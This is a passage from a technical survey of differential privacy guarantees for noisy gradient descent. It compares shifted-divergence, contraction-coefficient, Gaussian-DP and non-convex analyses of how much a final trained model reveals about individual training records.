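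The formula itself fails for a single step when the noise is small. With n = 10,000, b = 100, L = 1, σ = 0.005 and α = 2, it bounds the divergence at 0.0032. But the record enters the batch with probability 0.01 and can then move the model by four standard deviations of the noise, so the divergence can be at least 16 − 2 ln 100, or about 6.8. Ryffel and colleagues report higher accuracy than DP-SGD for logistic regression, but that comparison relies on the same privacy analysis.

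### How much does a step forget?

A noisy training step takes the current model and returns a random new one. Mathematicians call such a rule a Markov kernel. If the kernel gives similar outputs for every input, its output reveals little of what the input revealed.

Balle and colleagues turn several versions of this idea into privacy guarantees. Suppose every outcome is at least 1 − γ times as likely from one input as from any other. Applying the kernel to the output of an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm then gives (ε′, δ′)-DP with

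ε′ = ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = γδe^(ε′−ε).

The formula for ε′ is the same as for amplification by sampling, with γ in place of the sampling probability. The proof splits the kernel into two parts, so that with probability 1 − γ it draws the outcome from a distribution common to both runs, as if the record had never been sampled, and otherwise uses its input.

Gaussian noise on an unbounded space doesn't meet this condition for any γ below 1, because the noise cannot hide the difference between two models that are far enough apart. Balle and colleagues therefore use couplings, which pair up nearby models from the two runs, and recover the shifted-divergence bound without using shifted divergence. Couplings also led to their exponential gain under strict contraction, which reduces the amount of public data needed at the end of a pass. In the earlier example with 100 parameters, c = 0.99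 would lower the number of public records from about 9,400 to about 330.

*Privacy Amplification of Iterative Algorithms via Contraction Coefficients* also uses the idea of forgetting, but requires a bounded set of models. Asoodeh, Diaz and Calmon measure the difference between two distributions P and Q by the hockey-stick divergence, the largest value of P(A) − e^ε · Q(A) over all sets of outcomes A. This is exactly the smallest δ for a given ε, so they don't need to convert from Rényi divergence. They define a kernel's contraction coefficient as the largest possible ratio of the divergence after the kernel is applied to the divergence before. They prove that the worst case is a pair of distributions each concentrated at a single point. For Gaussian noise, these points are two models at opposite ends of the set. Multiplying the δ from the record's own step by the coefficients of all later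 steps gives the formula δ = A · B^(n−t) from the discussion of shuffling.

A proof by Balle and colleagues shows where the factor comes from:

1. Let P and Q be the two runs' distributions before the step. Remove the part of P that e^ε · Q covers, and remove the same part from e^ε · Q. Both runs send this part through the same kernel, so it cancels.
2. What remains of P has total weight δ. What remains of e^ε · Q has weight e^ε − 1 + δ and lies on different models.
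3. Rescale both remainders to have weight 1. The factor in front of the second is now 1 + (e^ε − 1)/δ instead of e^ε.
4. Each remainder is a mixture of single points, so the divergence after the kernel is at most δ times the divergence for the worst pair of points.

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the larger factor in line 3 is about 172,000, compared with 2.7 for the ordinary factor. If the noise per step is a quarter of the set's diameter, using the larger factor lowers the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.11. *Information Contraction under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) gives linear and non-linear inequalities of this kind for kernels that are differentially private with respect to their input.

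At ordinary noise levels each coefficient is close to 1, as in the discussion of shuffling, even with the larger factor. With D = 10 and ησ = 0.1, the product of 10,000 coefficients is still practically 1, although 10,000 draws of noise add up to a standard deviation of 10, as large as the whole set. The shifted-divergence argument accounts for this accumulated noise.

The coefficients can still describe cases that Rényi bounds handle poorly. As we saw, a second draw of Laplace noise doesn't improve ε when δ = 0. It can, however, reduce δ at a smaller ε. For a model with one parameter in an interval of length D and Laplace noise of scale v on each gradient, Asoodeh and colleagues obtain

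δ = (1 − e^(ε/2 − L/v)) · (1 − e^(ε/2 − cD/(2ηv)))^(n−t),

where a negative bracket counts as zero. If v = L, the record's own step gives ε = 2 with δ = 0. At ε = 1 it leaves a δ of 0.39. If the noise is so strong that cD = 2ηv, every later step multiplies this by another 0.39, and after ten of them δ is about 0.000035.

The product formula doesn't assume the loss is convex, so *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) can apply contraction coefficients to non-convex losses.

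### One draw of noise

A trainer can also add noise to the objective and then train without further randomness. This older method, called objective perturbation, draws a vector z from N(0, σ²I), adds ⟨z, w⟩ to the average loss F(w) and publishes the exact minimiser. At the minimiser, ∇F(w) + z = 0, so anyone who knows the dataset and the published model can compute z = −∇F(w). The values of z that produce the same model under two neighbouring datasets are therefore at most 2L/n apart, and the Gaussian density determines how much this changes the model's probability.

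In practice, the optimiser stops before it reaches the exact minimum. Watkins and Arora address this in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*. They start from a fixed public model, repeat the update w − η(∇F(w) + z) with the same z each time, and publish the last model.

The proof shows that, after enough steps, different values of z lead to different final models, except for rare, unusually large draws of z, whose probability it adds to δ. The noise recovered from the final model w is then −∇F(w) plus an error that shrinks like (1 − ηm)^T. The proof must compare the Gaussian densities and also how much the two maps from z to w stretch or squeeze volume. For generalized linear models, replacing one record changes the curvature of the loss in at most two directions, so the volume comparison adds little.

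As T grows, the guarantee approaches

δ ≤ e^(−u²/2) + (4L/(nσ)) · Q((ε − ε₀)nσ/(2L)), with ε₀ = 2L²/(n²σ²) + ln(1 + h/(nm)).

Here u sets the cut-off for large draws, h is the largest curvature of one record's loss, and Q(x) is the average amount by which a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x, counting zero when it doesn't. The formula applies to ε ≥ ε₀.

The theorem gives no guarantee unless the number of steps T exceeds a minimum of order 1/(ηm) times a logarithm. Beyond that minimum, extra steps slightly improve the guarantee, whereas they usually weaken it. In a worked example with a million records, 10,000 parameters and m = 0.01, the minimum is 1,319 steps, and a run of 1,500 steps satisfies (1, 10⁻⁷)-DP. A more detailed version of the bound requires only 519 steps. The method is computationally heavy because every step uses the whole dataset. In a typical setting, Watkins and Arora's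 method needs on the order of n^(3/2) ln n gradients, whereas Snowball-SGD needs about n.

The method covers regularised generalized linear models, such as logistic regression with a penalty, if the second derivative of the loss changes smoothly and the parameters are unconstrained. The intermediate models must stay secret, and revealing them does more harm than in noisy SGD, where the noise from each record's own step would still protect it. Here, an observer who knows the starting model and sees the next two can compute ∇F(w₀) + z and ∇F(w₁) + z. Subtracting them cancels the noise and leaves ∇F(w₀) − ∇F(w₁), which for logistic regression depends on the data.

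Adding the noise once doesn't make the final model inherently more accurate. If the loss is a parabola with the same curvature in every direction, full-batch noisy gradient descent and adding the noise once both produce a Gaussian centred on the same minimiser, so equal privacy requires equal variance in the published model.

The table compares the assumptions and results of these approaches with those of the shifted-divergence argument.

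| Argument | Main assumptions | Released model | Dependence on the number of steps T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted divergence | Convex, Lipschitz, smooth loss; bounded set for the plateau | Last noisy model | Grows with T, then stays constant after about Dn/(Lη) steps |
| Diffusion, full batches | Strongly convex, smooth loss; bounded gradient differences | Last noisy model | Approaches a plateau exponentially, over a few multiples of 1/(ηm) steps |
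| Diffusion, mini-batches | Same as for full batches | Last noisy model | Approaches a plateau that depends on the record's position or on the sampling method |
| Couplings with strict contraction | Strongly convex, Lipschitz, smooth loss; one pass | Last noisy model | A record's Rényi bound falls exponentially with the steps after its use |
| Contraction coefficients | Bounded set; noise comparable to its diameter for a useful gain | Last noisy model | δ falls by a constant factor with each step after the record's use |
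| Perturbed objective | Strongly convex generalized linear model with smoothly changing curvature; no constraints | Last model of a run with one draw of noise | No guarantee below a minimum T, then a slight improvement towards a limit |

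## How exact can the guarantee be made?

Most of the bounds so far limit a Rényi divergence, and converting them to ε and δ loosens them. In the earlier example with δ = 10⁻⁶ and noise ten times the largest possible gap between two gradients, Mironov's conversion gave an ε of 0.53 for one use of a record and 5.8 for a hundred. The sharper conversion gives 0.43 and 5.2, and the true values are 0.40 and 4.9.

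A better conversion formula can't remove the whole difference. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible conversion from Rényi bounds at all orders, and proves that any tighter rule must use information about the algorithm beyond those bounds.

Quite different algorithms can satisfy the same Rényi bound, which limits how exact the guarantee can be. In randomized response, for example, a person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 0.74 and otherwise gives the opposite answer. This satisfies D_α ≤ 0.5α at every order, as do two Gaussians one standard deviation apart. But an observer who takes the person's answer at face value is right 74% of the time, while an observer who sees one draw from one of the Gaussians can identify which it came from only 69% of the time. A conversion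 that uses only the Rényi bound therefore has to allow for 74% accuracy.

### The attacker's two kinds of error

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define privacy in terms of the test an attacker would want to perform. The attacker sees the published model and must decide whether training used a particular person's record or a replacement. A false positive is deciding that training used the person's record when it used the replacement, and a false negative is the reverse.

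A tradeoff function gives the lowest false-negative rate that any test can achieve at each false-positive rate r. An attacker who ignores the model and says "used" at random with probability r has a false-negative rate of 1 − r. The line 1 − r therefore represents perfect privacy, and a curve further below it means the model leaks more. An algorithm satisfies f-DP, for a given tradeoff function f, if its curve is nowhere below f for any pair of neighbouring datasets.

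The most useful curve comes from two Gaussians, N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1). The best test says "used" whenever the draw exceeds a threshold. To keep the false-positive rate at r, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(1 − r), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). A draw from N(μ, 1) falls below this threshold with probability

G_μ(r) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − r) − μ).

An algorithm has μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if its tradeoff curve is never below G_μ. With 5% false positives, an attacker can detect at most 13% of used records at μ = 0.5 and 26% at μ = 1, compared with 5% by guessing. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3, an attacker can bring both error rates down to 7%.

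Each valid pair of ε and δ corresponds to a straight line that stays on or below the curve, so the curve contains all of these pairs at once. For μ-GDP, the exact conversion is

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

This formula gives the true values in the opening example, which are 0.40 for μ = 0.1 and 4.9 for μ = 1. Composition is also simple, because publishing a μ₁-GDP output and a μ₂-GDP output together satisfies √(μ₁² + μ₂²)-GDP.

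Converting a GDP guarantee to a Rényi bound and back weakens the guarantee. A μ-GDP algorithm satisfies D_α ≤ αμ²/2 at every order. According to *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen, Pandey and Awan, 2026), the best GDP guarantee that follows from this Rényi bound is between 1.25μ and 2μ. The loss is smallest for small μ. At μ = 1 the guarantee becomes 1.28, and randomized response with probability 0.74 shows that it can't be lower. Chen and colleagues also prove that when only Rényi bounds of this form are available for the separate steps, converting each one to GDP before composing gives a smaller μ than converting the total.

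### Why the shift does not carry over

The 2018 proof moves one distribution by a limited distance and then measures the Rényi divergence. The natural counterpart for tradeoff curves would use the move that gives the highest curve, but there may be no such move because two curves can cross. One move might make the attacker's task hardest at a false-positive rate of 1%, and another at 50%.

For tradeoff functions, the composition step needs one move that works for the whole curve. Rényi divergence avoids this problem because at a fixed order it is a single number, so some move always comes as close to its minimum as we like, and the proof can use different moves for different orders. Bok, Su and Altschuler note that other researchers had called the extension to tradeoff functions an open problem. Bok and his coauthors solve it for noisy training by constructing a suitable move explicitly,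 without solving the general problem of finding the best one.

### Steering one run onto another

Consider full-batch training on two neighbouring datasets. Before any noise, a gradient step takes a model w to φ(w) with one dataset and to φ′(w) with the other. The two runs are

X_{k+1} = φ(X_k) + Z_{k+1} and X′_{k+1} = φ′(X′_k) + Z′_{k+1},

where each draw of noise has standard deviation ησ. Both maps are c-contractions. They send the same model to places at most s = ηΔ/n apart, where Δ is the largest possible gap between two records' gradients, or 2L for L-Lipschitz losses.

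Bok, Su and Altschuler add an auxiliary run Y, which they call a shifted interpolated process:

1. Start Y at the same point as X′.
2. Compute φ(X_k), where X is about to go before its noise, and φ′(Y_k), where Y would go if it followed the same rule as X′.
3. Move Y to the weighted average λφ(X_k) + (1 − λ)φ′(Y_k), with a weight λ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance for this step.
4. Add to Y the same draw of noise that X receives.
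5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until the last step, and set λ = 1 there, so that Y lands exactly on X.

Altschuler and Chewi's steered walk uses the same idea for two runs that start at different points and then follow identical maps. Here the runs start at the same point but their maps differ at every step, so Y would drift away from X again even after catching up.

Since Y ends exactly where X does, comparing X with X′ at the end is the same as comparing Y with X′. Before noise, Y follows the rule φ′ except for a push of λ(φ(X_k) − φ′(Y_k)) at each step. If X and Y are at most z_k apart, the contraction reduces this distance to at most cz_k, and the difference between the datasets adds at most s. The push therefore has length at most

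a_{k+1} = λ(cz_k + s),

and the distance left for later is at most z_{k+1} = (1 − λ)(cz_k + s). These limits hold with certainty because the shared noise moves X and Y by the same amount.

The fresh noise in each step hides that step's push. The push is random, but telling the attacker its value can only help the attacker. For any given value, the attacker has to distinguish two Gaussians whose means are at most a_{k+1} apart, which costs at most a_{k+1}/(ησ) in GDP. Composing the costs of all the pushes gives

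μ = √(a₁² + … + a_T²)/(ησ).

Setting λ = 1 at every step makes each push s long and recovers the ordinary composition bound. A smaller λ before the last step can give a tighter bound. With two steps and c = 1/2, a push of 0.6s in step 1 leaves 0.4s. The next map halves that remainder to 0.2s, and the different record adds at most s, so the last push is at most 1.2s. The squared lengths sum to at most 1.8s², compared with 2s² for composition.

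To find the best schedule for T steps, we follow the remaining distance to the end, where it has to be zero. This requires

a_T + c·a_{T−1} + … + c^(T−1)·a₁ = s(1 − c^T)/(1 − c).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of squares is smallest when each push is proportional to its coefficient in this equation. The pushes therefore grow by a factor of 1/c from each step to the next, as the best shifts did under strict contraction. Dividing the resulting sum by η²σ² and taking the square root gives

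μ = (Δ/(nσ)) · √[((1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T)) · ((1 + c)/(1 − c))].

The theorem covers m-strongly convex, β-smooth losses and any step size η below 2/β, with c equal to the larger of |1 − ηm| and |1 − ηβ|. For step sizes up to 2/(β + m), c is 1 − ηm, and the theorem's μ is the smallest that holds for all such losses.

For losses that are only convex, on a bounded set, Y can branch off from X′ late in the run, when the two runs are at most D apart. This turns the plateau for convex losses into a GDP guarantee that is correct up to a constant factor. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the same lemma to training without a central server.

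### A loss that attains the bound

A model with one parameter, w, shows that the formula for strongly convex losses is exact. Let every record have the loss mw²/2, whose gradient is mw, and let training start at w = 0. The neighbouring dataset replaces one record with another whose gradient is mw − Δ. Each step multiplies w by c = 1 − ηm and adds noise of standard deviation ησ. On the neighbouring dataset, each step also adds s = ηΔ/n.

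Every step is linear, so both models remain Gaussian. After T steps, the distance between their means is

s(1 + c + … + c^(T−1)) = s(1 − c^T)/(1 − c),

and both have the variance

η²σ²(1 + c² + … + c^(2(T−1))) = η²σ²(1 − c^(2T))/(1 − c²).

The distance divided by the standard deviation is exactly the μ of the theorem. The tradeoff curve for these two final models is G_μ, so an attacker can achieve every pair of error rates that the theorem allows. Bok, Su and Altschuler believe this is the only exact analysis for more than one step, apart from the calculation above for quadratic losses.

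The table uses Δ/(nσ) = 0.01, c = 0.99 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Steps | μ from composition | Exact μ | ε from composition | Exact ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.141 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.141 | 4.4 | 0.50 |

For the first hundred steps, the composition bound is nearly exact. After that, contraction removes the influence of earlier steps about as fast as new steps add more, and μ levels off at 0.01 · √199, or 0.141. At a 5% false positive rate, an attacker who sees the model after 10,000 steps can detect at most 6.6% of the records used in training, whereas the composition bound would allow 26%.

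### How much of the gain is new?

For small steps, (1 + c)/(1 − c) is about 2/(ηm), so the exact plateau in Rényi form is about αΔ²/(ηmn²σ²), half the plateau that Chourasia and colleagues obtained from the diffusion argument. Bok, Su and Altschuler report this factor-of-two improvement over earlier Rényi bounds. Because the Rényi bound is proportional to 1/σ², halving it allows σ to fall by a factor of √2, or about 29%, which is less than the halving of noise they describe. Avoiding the conversion from Rényi bounds reduces the required noise a little further.

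The factor of two can also be obtained without tradeoff functions. The 2018 shifted-divergence proof gives the Rényi bound αμ²/2 with the same values of a_k, because the distribution of Y at each step is a valid choice for the moved distribution. The tradeoff function adds the exact conversion to ε and δ.

Bok, Su and Altschuler also test their bounds on logistic regression with MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They use batches of 1,500 images in a fixed cycle, a step size of 0.05, σ = 0.01 and a penalty that gives m = 0.002. They clip each image's feature vector to length 8 and its gradient to length 5, so Δ is 10. For this kind of training, they prove that a run of E passes with N batches per pass has

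μ = (Δ/(bσ)) · √[1 + c^(2N−2) · (1 − c²)/(1 − c^N)² · (1 − c^(N(E−1)))/(1 + c^(N(E−1)))].

The 1 under the root comes from the record's last use, and the rest comes from earlier passes. The table gives the corresponding values of ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, with a column for random batches under ordinary accounting.

| Passes | Fixed cycle, composition | Fixed cycle, earlier Rényi bound | Fixed cycle, new bound | Random batches, composition | Test accuracy, fixed cycle |
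|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.5 | 5.82 | 4.34 | 4.44 | 90.1% |
| 100 | 49.9 | 7.61 | 5.60 | 6.65 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 83.8 | 9.88 | 7.58 | 10.1 | 91.4% |

The composition bound for a fixed cycle is a weak baseline, because training with random batches achieves practically the same accuracy, and ordinary accounting gives it an ε of 4.44 at 50 passes. The new bound is clearly better only in longer runs, and it requires keeping the intermediate models secret instead of the batches.

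Strong convexity contributes little here. With ηm = 0.0001, all 8,000 steps of the longest run shrink an old difference only to 45% of its size. Setting c = 1 in the formula leaves μ at 0.99 for 50 passes and raises it from 1.59 to 1.63 for 200. With c = 1, the formula is the 2018 bound for several passes, applied to batches and written as GDP. Even after conversion from its Rényi form, that bound gives an ε of about 4.7 at 50 passes and 8.4 at 200, so the Rényi column in the table isn't the best guarantee available from earlier theory.

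The experiment also clips gradients using Ye and Shokri's method. Clipping can break convexity when there are three or more classes, and MNIST has ten, so the values of ε depend on an assumption that the clipped training steps may not satisfy.

### Random batches

The exact formula does not extend to random batches. To benefit from sampling, the proof must apply the pushes that depend on the replaced record only when the batch contains that record. If the last batch omits the record, then no weight λ can make Y equal X by the end.

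For strongly convex losses, Bok, Su and Altschuler build two auxiliary runs, one following each original run, and use half of the last step's noise variance to hide the remaining distances. On a bounded convex set, one auxiliary run is enough, but every step must divide its noise between hiding the old distance and hiding the sampled record, as in Altschuler and Talwar's proof. Both results are valid tradeoff functions that stop getting worse as training continues, but they have no simple closed form, and dividing the noise weakens the guarantees by a constant factor.

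### Can a Rényi bound still win?

A privacy accountant is a program that adds up the privacy loss of a training run. Some accountants add Rényi divergences, and others, called lossless, track the whole tradeoff curve or something equivalent to it. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, shows that, despite the name, a lossless accountant sometimes gives a higher ε than a Rényi accountant for DP-SGD with random batches of a fixed size and neighbouring datasets that differ by replacement.

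Both kinds of accountant start from a worst-case pair of distributions for one step. With probability p, the batch includes the record in question, which takes the place of some other record. This moves the average gradient by a vector u in one run and by v in the other. Clipping limits the lengths of u, v and u − v, but the worst choice of u and v depends on which run makes an outcome more likely. The worst case has u at full length and v = 0 for outcomes that are more likely in the first run, and the reverse for outcomes that are less likely in it.

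A lossless accountant needs one pair that is at least as bad in both respects, so it combines the two cases. An actual training step may not be that bad in both respects at once, so the accountant can overstate the privacy loss, and the excess builds up over thousands of steps. A Rényi accountant working at a single order needs only the pair with the largest divergence at that order. Bok proves that for this pair, u, v and the origin form an isosceles triangle.

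In long training runs, the better pair can make up for the loss in conversion. With p = 0.01, noise of twice the clipping threshold and δ = 10⁻⁶, the Rényi accountant gives an ε of 1.77 after 250 steps, compared with 1.34 for the lossless accountant. After 4,000 steps the values are 4.75 and 5.28, and after 32,000 they are 15.8 and 18.2. Across all the settings that Bok lists, the Rényi accountant lowers ε by at most 13% relative to the lossless accountant. In some short runs its ε is more than three times as high, and when the noise equals the clipping threshold its ε is higher at every length listed.

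Both accountants use composition, so their guarantees hold even if the trainer publishes every intermediate model. Bok describes bounds for the final model as complementary, since they can be much lower but require assumptions such as convexity. The finding doesn't affect the exact formula for full batches, because the same two Gaussians are the worst case for every test, so a Rényi bound has no better pair to use. It could matter for the final model with random batches, because the 2024 bounds also compose the combined worst case over many steps. A Rényi version with a better pair for each order might therefore give a lower ε in long runs.

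## Does the result hold without convexity?

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theorems above do not cover them. The 2018 proof uses convexity only in the contraction lemma, which requires that a gradient step never moves two models further apart. A loss with two valleys does not meet this requirement.

The loss (w² − 1)²/4, for a model with one parameter w, has minima at w = −1 and w = 1 and a local maximum between them at w = 0. Its slope is w³ − w, so a gradient step of size 0.1 sends w to 1.1w − 0.1w³. Near w = 0 the cubic term is negligible, and each step multiplies the gap between two models by about 1.1. Two models that start at −0.01 and 0.01 reach about −0.78 and 0.78 after 50 steps, so the gap grows from 0.02 to about 1.56.

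Later noise only partly hides such a gap, as with the walks that doubled their positions. Suppose replacing a record creates a gap s across the ridge, and every step adds noise of standard deviation τ. If every map multiplies distances across the ridge by 1.1, the divergence never falls below 17% of the composition bound, however many steps follow.

With s = τ = 0.05, an observer who guesses based on which valley the final model is in is right about 58% of the time. In the plain random walk, the observer's accuracy fell to 52% after 100 steps. Here it stays near 58% for a very long time, because a model needs billions of steps on average to cross back over the ridge, according to the standard estimate for a particle escaping from a well. So for this loss and starting point, both the proof and the conclusion of the 2018 theorem fail.

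### A loss that stores the evidence from every step

In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) constructed a much more extreme example, in which the last model reveals as much as all the intermediate models together. This disproves other researchers' conjecture that hiding the intermediate models would improve the guarantee even for non-convex losses in general.

The construction uses ordinary DP-SGD with the step size and clipping threshold both set to 1. It sums the clipped gradients instead of averaging them, and each record enters a batch with probability q. One dataset contains only zeros, and its neighbour has one extra record with the value 1.

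Consider first an observer who sees every model, and let each record's gradient simply be its value. With the first dataset, the noisy gradient v in each step comes from N(0, σ²). With the second, it comes from N(1, σ²) whenever the batch includes the extra record. The evidence in v is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two datasets:

ℓ(v) = ln(1 − q + q · e^((2v − 1)/(2σ²))).

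The best possible test adds up ℓ(v) over all steps and compares the total with a threshold. Someone who sees only the last model normally can't compute this total, because the model contains the sum of the noisy gradients and not the separate values. Annamalai's gradient function stores the total in the model. The model is a single number made of a multiple of 10, which encodes the total so far, and a remainder, which is the latest v.

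1. Round the model to the nearest multiple of 10 to recover the running total. What remains is v.
2. Compute ℓ(v), round it up to two decimal places and multiply it by 1,000.
3. Add the result to the model and subtract v.
4. Add the values of the records in the batch and the usual noise, which together form the next v.

For example, take q = 0.1 and σ = 1. A model of 371.2 holds a total of 0.37 and a latest value of v = 1.2. Since ℓ(1.2) is 0.097, which rounds up to 0.10, the step adds 100 and subtracts 1.2. The next model is 470 plus a new noisy gradient. (The printed gradient has the wrong sign for an update that subtracts it, but reversing the sign fixes this.)

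Clipping limits each record's gradient to length 1, but the model may have to move by hundreds. The construction therefore spreads the movement equally over all the records in the batch, which is why the dataset contains 10 billion zeros. The large dataset also makes the movement accurate. The batch size is random, but at q = 0.01 it typically varies by only about 0.01%, so a movement of 1,000 is off by about 0.1. The noise must also be too small to change the rounded total, so if σ is larger, the construction stores the total in multiples of 100 or 1,000.

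With one parameter, a function like this is always the slope of some loss, and here that loss is non-convex. The observer applies the function once more to the last model to add the evidence from the final step, which gives the total up to rounding.

Annamalai also ran a privacy audit of the construction, training 5,000 times on each dataset. The audit covered theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, both for q = 0.1 with 100 steps and for q = 0.01 with 1,024 steps. Each threshold on the recovered total gives a false positive rate and a false negative rate. The measured ε is the value, on a grid from 0.5 to 20, whose theoretical tradeoff curve best fits these rates. Averaged over five repetitions, the measured ε closely matched the theoretical ε in all eight cases. Some estimates were slightly above the theoretical value, which a correct guarantee does not allow, but they have no confidence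 intervals, and the theoretical values lie within two standard deviations of them.

A linear loss shows how much hiding the intermediate models could have protected the extra record. With σ = 0.5, q = 0.01 and 1,024 steps, the record moves the final model by about 10 in total, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 16. But the constructed loss preserves the evidence from each use of the record separately, and a single use shifts v by two standard deviations of that step's noise.

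The counterexample rules out a theorem that covers every loss, but we can infer little from it about ordinary losses. Its gradient function depends on q, σ and the expected batch size, and is designed only to store evidence. Annamalai leaves open whether the usual neural network losses have some property that restores the amplification.

### What a bounded set gives for free

If training keeps the model in a convex set of diameter D and clips gradients to length C, the privacy loss levels off for any loss function. At the start of the last step, the two runs are at most D apart. The clipped gradient step moves each of them by at most ηC, and then the last draw of noise hides the difference. This gives

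D_α ≤ α(D + 2ηC)²/(2η²σ²),

however long the run. A plateau without convexity is therefore easy to prove, and what matters is its height. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, accordingly ask for a bound that improves on both composition and the cost of hiding the distance D with a single draw, αD²/(2η²σ²).

In *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, Asoodeh and Diaz use random batches to improve on the guarantee from the last draw of noise. They assume that the parameters stay in a bounded convex set and that gradients are clipped, but the loss need not be convex or smooth. They fix ε and track δ at each step. Let p be the probability that a batch contains the replaced record, and let θ be the δ at which one draw of noise hides a distance of D + 2ηC for that ε.

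If the batch omits the record, both runs apply the same update, and the noise multiplies the existing δ by at most θ. If the batch contains the record, the proof assumes the worst, that the two runs are perfectly distinguishable before the noise. The noise then reduces δ from 1 to θ. Averaging the two cases gives

δ_t ≤ (1 − p)θ · δ_{t−1} + pθ,

which converges exponentially to pθ/(1 − (1 − p)θ). With full batches, p is 1 and the limit is θ, so the last draw does all the work.

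Asoodeh and Diaz plot an example in which the set has diameter 3, the noise added to the model at each step has standard deviation 1, and p = 0.001. For δ = 10⁻³, ε levels off at about 3.6. But adding noise to every parameter with a standard deviation a third of the set's diameter would ruin most models. It also makes each step so private that composition gives a lower ε for at least the first 800 million steps. Asoodeh and Diaz could not show that their bound levels off for a version that replaces the projection with a penalty on large parameters.

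### Adding up noise when steps stretch gaps

A lower plateau requires using the noise from many steps, as the convex proof does. Smoothness allows this to some extent, because the gradients of a β-smooth loss at two models a distance s apart differ by at most βs. A gradient step therefore multiplies the distance by at most c = 1 + ηβ, whether or not the loss is convex. Clipping preserves this bound because it projects each gradient onto a ball, which never moves two gradients further apart.

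Chien and Li use this factor in the shifted-divergence proof. As in the proof for convex losses on a bounded set, they examine only the last R steps and split the noise between the old distance D and the difference in datasets. With full batches and an even split, their bound is

D_α ≤ (α/σ²) · (4C²R/n² + D²/(η² · (c^(−2) + c^(−4) + … + c^(−2R)))).

If c = 1, the sum in the second denominator equals R, so a large R makes the second term as small as we like. If c is greater than 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(c² − 1). Even if all the noise went towards hiding the old distance, the plateau would therefore remain above

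(c² − 1) · αD²/(2η²σ²).

With ηβ = 0.1, this floor is 21% of the privacy loss from hiding D with a single noise draw. The floor doesn't depend on n, whereas the convex plateau is inversely proportional to n.

Chien and Li choose R and the split numerically, and also treat random and cyclic batches. Their main plot uses a dataset of five records, with D = 1, η = 0.1, β = 1, C = 2 and noise of standard deviation 1 added to the model at each step. The formula then gives a plateau of about 0.27α, compared with 0.5α for hiding D with one draw of noise, and the composition bound exceeds this plateau after about 85 steps. With 10,000 records, the composition bound would take more than 100 million passes over the data to reach even the floor of 0.105α.

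They also weaken smoothness to Hölder continuity, which Bravo and colleagues used. It requires the gradients at two models a distance s apart to differ by at most M · s^p, with p above 0. This allows some losses with unlimited curvature, but the gradient still can't jump. They illustrate it with a small neural network that classifies iris flowers. They estimated the constant by sampling pairs of nearby models, so the resulting value isn't a guarantee.

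### Weakly convex losses

The factor 1 + ηβ can greatly overstate how much a step widens the gap between two models. On the interval from −1.8 to 1.8, the curvature of the double-well loss reaches 8.7 at the ends, so 1 + ηβ is 1.87 for a step size of 0.1. But no step in the interval multiplies the gap by more than 1.1, because at this step size upward curvature pulls models together and only downward curvature pushes them apart.

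Kong and Ribero (2024), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, therefore measure the downward curvature separately. A loss is ν-weakly convex if adding ν‖w‖²/2 makes it convex, so the double well has ν = 1. For ν-weakly convex, β-smooth losses and step sizes up to 1/(β + ν), they show that an unclipped gradient step multiplies distances by at most

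c = √(1 + 2ην · (1 + ν/(2(β + ν)))).

For the double well on this interval, c is 1.10, almost exactly the true value.

Their batches follow a fixed cycle, as in many training systems, and they allow a convex regulariser with corners. If clipping never changes a gradient, their bound after E passes with N batches per pass is

D_α ≤ (4αC²/(b²σ²)) · (1 + E/(1 + c^(−2) + … + c^(−2(N−1)))).

This bound does not require a bounded set, but it grows with the number of passes. In the double well with many batches per pass, each pass adds about 35% as much as it would under composition, which gives 2αC²E/(b²σ²) for the same cycle.

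When clipping does change gradients, Kong and Ribero require a step size of at most 1/(2(β + ν)) and use √2 · c in place of c. The sum in the denominator is then always below 2, and their bound is higher than the composition bound for any number of passes. The simpler factor 1 + ηβ also holds with clipping and is smaller than √2 when ηβ is below 0.41.

On a bounded set, the privacy loss has a proven bound of α(cD + 2ηC/b)²/(2η²σ²), which stays constant as training continues. Chien and Li observe that this bound always exceeds the privacy loss from hiding D with one draw of noise, and that it doesn't approach zero as the dataset grows. In long runs, their own non-convex bound doesn't approach zero either, because of the floor.

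### Closed formulas and wireless training

Liang and colleagues prove a closed-form bound for random batches, clipped gradients and smooth losses on a bounded set, without restrictions on α. In most settings, its main term is close to α(1 + ηβ)²D²/(2η²σ²), because the proof uses only the last step to hide the distance left from earlier steps. They point out that this bound grows with D², while the plateau in the convex case grows with D. The convex proof gets the lower power by spreading the distance over many steps, which helps little when each step increases the distance that remains.

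*When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning* (Chen, Liang and Tu, 2026) extends this analysis to devices that send their gradients simultaneously over one radio channel. The signals add up in the air, and the channel's noise provides the privacy. The losses may be non-convex but must be smooth, and the parameters must stay in a bounded set. The privacy guarantee is the smaller of a sum over the rounds and a constant that depends on D.

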